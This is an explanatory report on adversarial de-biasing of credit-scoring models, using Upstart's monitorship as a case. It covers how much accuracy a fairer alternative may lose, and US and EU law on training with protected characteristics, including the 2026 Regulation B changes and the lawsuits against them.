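Upstart told Relman Colfax, its independent monitor, that it had deployed a method based on adversarial de-biasing. Relman Colfax noted in its March 2024 final report that it had not validated the method. Citing operational costs, Upstart planned to use the method when a group's approval ratio fell below 0.80. For ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, it would keep using a more traditional search unless the model also overpredicted the group's risk of default. Relman Colfax recommended using the new method, if it proved effective, whenever the ratio was below 0.90.

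### What the monitor found

The monitorship began in December 2020 under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The groups were concerned that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage people who attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker.

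Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one minority group had the same average income as other colleges. Relman Colfax tested the model only after these changes, so its reports do not show the effect of the changes.

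In its third report, from September 2022, Relman Colfax found that the approval ratio for Black applicants, which had been low in early 2021, was below 0.90 again in data from the third quarter of 2021 and in Upstart's own figures for the first quarter of 2022. The public report omits many exact results to protect commercial information. Relman Colfax stresses that a disparity alone does not prove a violation of the law, and says that in its experience with other credit models, a significant disparity for at least one protected group is not unusual.

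The monitor tested separately for close proxies, which it defined as inputs whose predictive value comes solely or largely from their correlation with a protected attribute. It first trained models to predict the attribute from all of Upstart's inputs. The table shows the models' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of predicted group members who belong to the group with the share of actual members the model finds.

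| Attribute | Guessing without the inputs | Best model using the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

Relman Colfax judged the improvement for sex too small to matter and found no single input that strongly predicted sex. Some inputs did predict age well, so the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without those inputs. If an input predicts repayment only because it reveals age, it should add little when all the borrowers are in the same age group. Removing the inputs made at least one of the models slightly but significantly less accurate.

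The monitor concluded that it had no quantitative evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. For age, this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the test shows only that the inputs do not work solely as proxies. If the remaining effect is small, they could still work largely as proxies. Upstart later agreed to cap some time-related inputs more tightly, so that very long histories count the same as moderately long ones.

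The tests examined inputs one at a time, but Relman Colfax acknowledges that the model could combine harmless-looking inputs into a proxy. The race labels came from BISG, whose random errors make inputs look less predictive of race than they are.

### How much accuracy may an alternative lose?

The disparity for Black applicants led Relman Colfax to search for a less discriminatory alternative. It tried different combinations of inputs and different training settings, without using an adversary. Upstart describes both approaches as disappointing in its account of the Universal LDA. Relman Colfax focused on two of the resulting models. Their error is measured in points on Upstart's confidential scale, which covers both default and early repayment.

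| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 2 predicted default as well as Upstart's model did, so its extra error probably came from predicting early repayment. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's model predicts correctly, which favours that model over any alternative whose predictions differ. Relman Colfax, however, found signs that Upstart's model overpredicted default.

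Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished. Relman Colfax therefore recommended a rule for future models, but it and Upstart could not agree on the rule.

Upstart and Relman Colfax disagree about how to compare models' errors. Upstart splits its loan data into parts, called folds, and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. Relman Colfax would accept an alternative model if its average error is within one standard error of the current model's average. The standard error measures how much that average would vary with different data. Upstart instead compares the two models' errors on each fold and tests whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero.

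The errors below are invented, but they give the current model a standard error of 10 points, the value that Relman Colfax calculated.

| Fold | Current model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 475 | 5 |
| 2 | 490 | 494 | 4 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 5 | 530 | 536 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| Standard error | 10 | 10.2 | 0.3 |

The alternative passes under the monitor's rule because 505 is within 10 points of 500, but it fails under Upstart's because it is consistently about 5 points worse. Some folds contain borrowers who are harder to predict, which raises both models' errors. Subtracting one model's error from the other's in each fold removes that shared variation and reveals the small difference between them.

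Upstart argues that its business depends on accuracy because the banks and investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to errors in predicted risk. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, told American Banker that regulators had given no sign of being comfortable with less accurate predictions of default. He also said Upstart had found a different change that made its model fairer without reducing accuracy. Relman Colfax did not verify Upstart's claim that its approach can substantially reduce disparities.

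Relman Colfax, the monitor, replies that a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter in practice. Alternative models often do slightly worse on the measure the original was built to optimise, so a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt one, and testing risks becoming "window-dressing". Relman Colfax concedes that a court might side with Upstart.

The best evidence from the monitor, Relman Colfax, comes from an experiment in which it trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better in two of five subsets. However, the firm had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so the alternative may have had an unfair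 advantage. The experiment also used a simpler model than Upstart's.

Upstart's test is the better way to find out whether an alternative model is less accurate, but it does not show whether the loss of accuracy matters. The monitor's test is meant to show that, but it relies on a quantity that has little to do with what the loss would cost the lender. With 15 folds instead of five, the permitted loss would shrink from 10 points to about 5, although an extra point of error would cost the lender just as much. Losses could also build up if each accepted alternative became the baseline for the next comparison.

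A limit based on the lender's own behaviour would be easier to defend. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders accept an alternative model if it loses no more accuracy than they would tolerate in an existing model before rebuilding it. Upstart typically updates its model only for a gain of at least 1 point, which suggests that it considers smaller differences unimportant. By that standard, Model 2's loss of 4.8 points would still be too large.

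The choice of rule matters for adversarial de-biasing because a heavier penalty usually reduces accuracy. Under Upstart's rule, a lender could use only penalties light enough that the drop in accuracy is statistically undetectable. The monitor's rule would allow heavier penalties, which would probably make disparities smaller.

### What federal examiners found

In September 2024 Zest AI, Upstart, two other technology companies and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a non-profit group, wrote to federal regulators. Their letter, *Opportunities for the CFPB and FHFA to Reduce Discrimination in Financial Services* (2024), says that many lenders are reluctant to adopt new fairness tools. It suggests that some avoid better tests because they do not want to find a problem they would have to fix. The companies sell lending or fairness technology, so they stand to gain from stricter expectations.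 The signatories asked regulators to publish what examiners were seeing and to clarify when lenders must search for alternatives.

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) described examinations of credit card lenders. Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse approval and pricing outcomes than white applicants, and concluded that some of the lenders' credit models contributed. They then used open-source automated de-biasing tools to look for alternative models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found at least one alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well as the original.

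The CFPB's findings are stronger evidence than a vendor's claim, because its examiners worked with lenders' actual models and were not selling a product. But the CFPB gives no figures for accuracy or disparities and does not say how many models it reviewed. It also generally refers to "institutions" in the plural to protect lenders' identities, so a finding may concern only one lender.

The report does not name the de-biasing technique either. Open-source toolkits such as AIF360 and Fairlearn include adversarial methods among many others. The alternative models used the same type of machine-learning algorithm as the lenders' originals, which is a weak clue to the technique. If the originals were boosted trees, the examiners could not have used the standard adversarial method without modifying it.

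The CFPB told the lenders to search for alternatives themselves, to document the business needs their models serve, and to set standards for judging whether an alternative meets those needs. That leaves each lender to decide how much accuracy it can give up, which Upstart and its monitor could not agree on. The lenders had begun to develop search procedures by January 2025, but the report does not show whether any had started using a less discriminatory model.

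## Does the law allow a lender to train on protected characteristics?

US law does not clearly permit or forbid training an adversary on borrowers' race or sex. It does let lenders use age in a credit score, within limits. In the European Union, lenders can train on sex and age under ordinary data protection rules, but they need a special exception to use ethnic origin.

### Disparate treatment or neutral design?

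The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants on the basis of race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. Adversarial de-biasing uses race or sex to train the model but not to score applicants. Lawyers disagree about whether this is disparate treatment, and no court appears to have decided the question.

One can argue that de-biasing is disparate treatment because of what it does to individual applicants. In the toy example with a pure proxy, de-biasing pushed an applicant who resembled Group A below the cutoff. The lender rejects this person only because it trained on group labels, and it chose that training for its effect on the groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven engaged in disparate treatment when it discarded the results of firefighter promotion exams because white candidates had done much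 better than Black candidates. The Court ruled this way because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. A rejected applicant could argue that a lender does the same when it gives up its most accurate model because of the racial pattern in the scores.

The opposing argument is that the finished model applies one formula to everyone, so two applicants with the same inputs get the same score whatever their race. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A lender that de-biases a model before scoring anyone is more like that employer than like New Haven, whose candidates had already taken the exam. Kim (2022) argues similarly in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many ways of taking race into account when designing a model are not disparate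 treatment.

*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) treats methods such as adversarial de-biasing as a form of affirmative action and concludes that the law leaves room for them. That conclusion has been less secure since 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Another line of cases favours lenders. The same year, a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia public school's race-neutral admissions policy, although opponents said the school board had adopted it to change the school's racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision. All these cases concern employers, schools or universities, so they offer only analogies for lending.

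Offsetting through proxies weakens the lender's position. If the adversary only shrinks the weight on district, the lender can say that its model now relies less on a stand-in for race. If training instead gives a pure proxy a negative weight, the formula is still the same for everyone, but one of its terms serves only to change the groups' scores. A court could treat the lender's choice of the penalty that produced this weight as intent, even if no employee chose the weight itself.

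The table lists four practices in order of how directly race affects a decision. The risk of a disparate treatment claim probably rises from top to bottom.

| Practice | How the lender uses race |
|---|---|
| Training several models without race and choosing the fairest | To compare finished models |
| Adversarial training that only shrinks proxies' weights | To set weights |
| Adversarial training that gives proxies offsetting weights | To set weights that reward or penalise resemblance to a group |
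| A separate cutoff for each group | To decide each application |

### The disparate impact test

Disparate impact law gives lenders a reason to look for fairer models in the first place. The usual test has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a practice, such as a credit model, disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
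3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need.

A de-biased model can be the alternative in step three. A borrower's expert could train one and present it in court, or the lender could adopt one before anyone sues. It is harder to say how well the alternative has to perform. Until July 2026, the test in the official commentary on Regulation B was whether less disparate means could "reasonably" meet the need "as well". Upstart and its monitor could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative may lose. Both could find support in FinRegLab's results, where a higher approval ratio usually came with a small loss of AUC.

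Whether training on race is disparate treatment also affects step three. If it is unlawful, a court cannot fault a lender for failing to do it, and the borrower has to find an alternative by other means. If it is lawful, borrowers have an easy way to generate alternatives, and lenders will find it harder to say that none exists.

### Regulation B since July 2026

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test" from the regulation. The agency published the rule on April 22, and it took effect on July 21. The old text, from 1977, said Congress intended the test to apply to lending decisions, but the new text says the Act does not provide for it.

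The CFPB bases the change on the wording of ECOA, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes. The Fair Housing Act also bans actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and the Supreme Court relied on that phrase in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) when it allowed disparate impact claims under that law. ECOA has no comparable phrase about consequences. Opponents reply that a 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also point out that in *Inclusive Communities* the Court allowed these claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers property loans and similar transactions and has no such phrase either. The CFPB answers that this section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless unless disparate impact claims were possible, and that ECOA has nothing similar.

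Courts will decide whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. A federal appeals court allowed them in 1982, and two others have since assumed without deciding that they are possible. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that a borrower can therefore still bring a claim, but would have to persuade the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. In the meantime, ECOA protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

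That protection probably covers a lender that stops looking for less discriminatory alternatives. It is much less likely to cover one that trains on race, because nothing in the rule approves the practice. Several parts of the rule and its commentary make the practice look riskier:

- Neutral criteria are still illegal if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected attribute. A deliberately offsetting weight could fit that description.
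- Age is the only protected attribute that a credit scoring system may use as a variable. A lender can argue that the adversary's labels are not a variable in the finished system.
- When evaluating creditworthiness, lenders may not consider information that they are allowed to collect only for a self-test of their compliance. Self-reported race from such a test would be the best training data, but using it to set the weights of a credit model may break this rule.

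Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using estimates of race to check their own compliance. The agency declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Even testing with estimated race has no explicit approval, so training with it is harder to defend legally.

The CFPB also argued that disparate impact liability pushes lenders to treat similar people differently based on race to remove disparities, and that this would raise constitutional problems. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments, not private lenders, but a rejected applicant could use the same reasoning in a claim under ECOA.

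The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders openly reserve loans for groups that would otherwise struggle to get them. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs. In August 2026 seven federal agencies withdrew guidance from 2022 that had encouraged such programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

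For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, federal rules now give lenders little reason to de-bias their models by race, and lenders who do so still risk a disparate treatment claim.

### The lawsuits against the rule

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the changes. Two fair housing organisations and two fair lending compliance firms filed the first on May 27, 2026, in Washington, D.C. Their lawyers include Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart, according to its *NFHA versus Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the rule is arbitrary and contradicts the statute, that the CFPB skipped required procedures, and that its acting director was not validly appointed. NCLC notes that the suit does not seek to suspend the rule while the case continues.

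The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second lawsuit on October 29, in federal court in Massachusetts. They challenge the rule's removal of disparate impact, its limits on special purpose credit programs and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Neither court appears to have ruled by early December, so the rule remains in force.

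If the plaintiffs win on disparate impact, the court will probably restore the effects test and remove the new comment about proxies. Lenders outside the mortgage market would then again have a federal reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives. But the court could do this without deciding whether lenders may train on race during that search.

### Other federal agencies and mortgages

An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) said in September 2025 it would prioritise claims of intentional discrimination, and that the Justice Department removed disparate impact from one of its regulations that December. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like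 CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August 2026. Lenders are therefore unlikely to face more federal examinations like those of January 2025, in which the examiners themselves looked for less discriminatory models.

Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home equity and home improvement loans. In January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulations and leave the standards to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). A repeal would make the three-step test less predictable but would not end liability, because the Supreme Court based that liability on the statute itself in *Inclusive Communities*. Both sides of the dispute over training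 on protected characteristics can cite that decision. The Court warned against remedies that impose racial quotas, but said that housing authorities can pursue diversity by race-neutral means and that being aware of race does not make this unlawful.

The Fair Housing Act does not prohibit age discrimination, so the risk of a disparate impact claim under that law gives a mortgage lender a reason to de-bias by race or sex, but not by age.

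### State law

The states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. It describes disparate impact liability as lawful and enforceable, lists getting a loan among the activities that civil rights laws protect, and recommends collecting data to check for unfairness. The guidance creates no new duties, but it warns lenders that a federal retreat will not protect them from state enforcement. Massachusetts had already taken action against the student lender Earnest, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle claims that included a failure to test its models for disparate impact.

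New Jersey was not among the 14, but it adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association says that the rule makes mortgage lenders prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, which reverses the burden of proof in step three. The association also argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices that ECOA and the Fair Housing Act forbid.

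This lawsuit is more relevant to the training dispute than the two against the CFPB. If the court agrees that lenders cannot reduce disparities without illegally considering race, its reasoning could extend to an adversary trained on race. If it finds that lenders can comply by redesigning neutral criteria, supporters of adversarial training will be able to cite a useful precedent. The court had not ruled when Romero wrote.

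A lender that uses one model nationwide has to satisfy both sets of rules. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to refocus their ECOA compliance on disparate treatment and proxies but keep analyzing disparate impact, because many state laws still require it. The first practice in the table above fits that advice best, because race isn't used to set any model's weights.

### The special rule for age

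ECOA treats age differently. Lenders may favour older applicants, and a credit scoring system may use age as an input if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound" and does not count old age against applicants aged 62 or over. Under Regulation B, the second condition means that the value a system gives to being 62 or over must be at least as favourable as the lender's experience warrants, and at least as favourable as the value it gives to the best-treated younger age group.

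An adversary trained on age can make a model break this limit. Suppose people aged 62 or over score 0.86 on average and younger people score 0.78. If the predictor can see age, the easiest way to equalise the averages is to subtract 0.08 from every older applicant's score, which the law forbids. If the predictor cannot see age, training can have much the same effect by giving a long credit history less weight, or even negative weight. Credit history is a neutral input, but the new comment on proxies could apply if the lender intended to lower older people's scores.

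The standard adversary penalizes an advantage for older people as much as a disadvantage, even though the law allows the advantage, because its loss measures only how well scores reveal age. A lender could instead use a one-sided penalty, which applies only when older applicants score lower on average. The trials by Kozodoi and colleagues protected applicants under 25, so a US lender that did the same would need to check how this affected applicants over 62.

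According to the CFPB's commentary, the lender must also revalidate the system regularly and adjust it if it no longer predicts risk soundly. A model that gives everyone nearly the same score would fail this condition, so the lender could no longer use age as a predictive factor.

### Reasons for denial

Lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision or tell them how to get those reasons. According to the 1976 Senate report, this requirement is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants see what to improve or correct a mistake. NCLC notes that the 2026 rule left the requirement in place.

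The reasons a lender gives must be the factors that actually lowered the score. The official commentary says lenders cannot leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. Its example is the age of the applicant's car.

This creates a problem for models with offsetting weights. In the toy example, the principal reason for the rejection is the proxy, p. Suppose p is the number of accounts at department stores, a weak predictor of repayment. The lender would have to tell the applicant that this number lowered their score. That would be accurate but misleading, since the applicant would reasonably assume that such accounts are a sign of risk. The lender cannot give a more natural reason, such as income, unless it also lowered the score. The notice could also become evidence in a disparate treatment case, because the lender would have to explain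 why the model gave a weak predictor so much weight.

A separate adjuster like Upstart's raises the same issue. In the two-district example, the adjuster lowers a northern applicant's score from 0.91 to 0.825. If the cutoff is 0.85, the actual reason for denial is that the applicant lives in the North.

Lenders can avoid most of these problems by fixing the direction in which each input may affect the score, as Zest AI's patent describes, and by removing inputs with no plausible link to repayment.

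### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias and take measures to correct it. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU backed December 2, 2027 as the new date for credit scoring.

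Data protection law determines which labels an adversary can use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. A lender that trains on sex or age needs only an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the borrower's. To train on ethnic origin, it must meet one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. Guessing ethnic origin from surnames is unlikely to avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts are also protected.

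Article 10(5) of the AI Act adds an exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems. It lets developers process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary, under several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The developer limits reuse of the data, secures them and controls who has access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
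- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The developer records why it needed the data.

Adversarial de-biasing fits these conditions imperfectly. The ban on access by others makes it hard for a lender to send borrowers' ethnic origin to an outside software company. The deletion requirement is awkward because a lender needs the labels again to retrain the model, or to audit it when its applicants change. The first condition also means a lender should test whether a method that needs no sensitive data works well enough.

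The EU applies a stricter rule to the finished predictor. From November 20, 2026, its new consumer credit directive bars lenders from using special categories of data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness. Like US law, EU law separates developing a model from judging an applicant, but an EU statute expressly allows sensitive data in development under set conditions. That permission comes from data rules and does not settle whether offsetting weights are discriminatory. EU equality law bans direct discrimination by ethnic origin and sex in access to services, as well as neutral practices that disadvantage a group without good justification.

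Rejected applicants have a right to an explanation in the EU too. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 it added that people can demand a clear explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a formula alone is not enough. The Court suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For a model with offsetting weights, such a description could show that an applicant would have got the loan with fewer store accounts.
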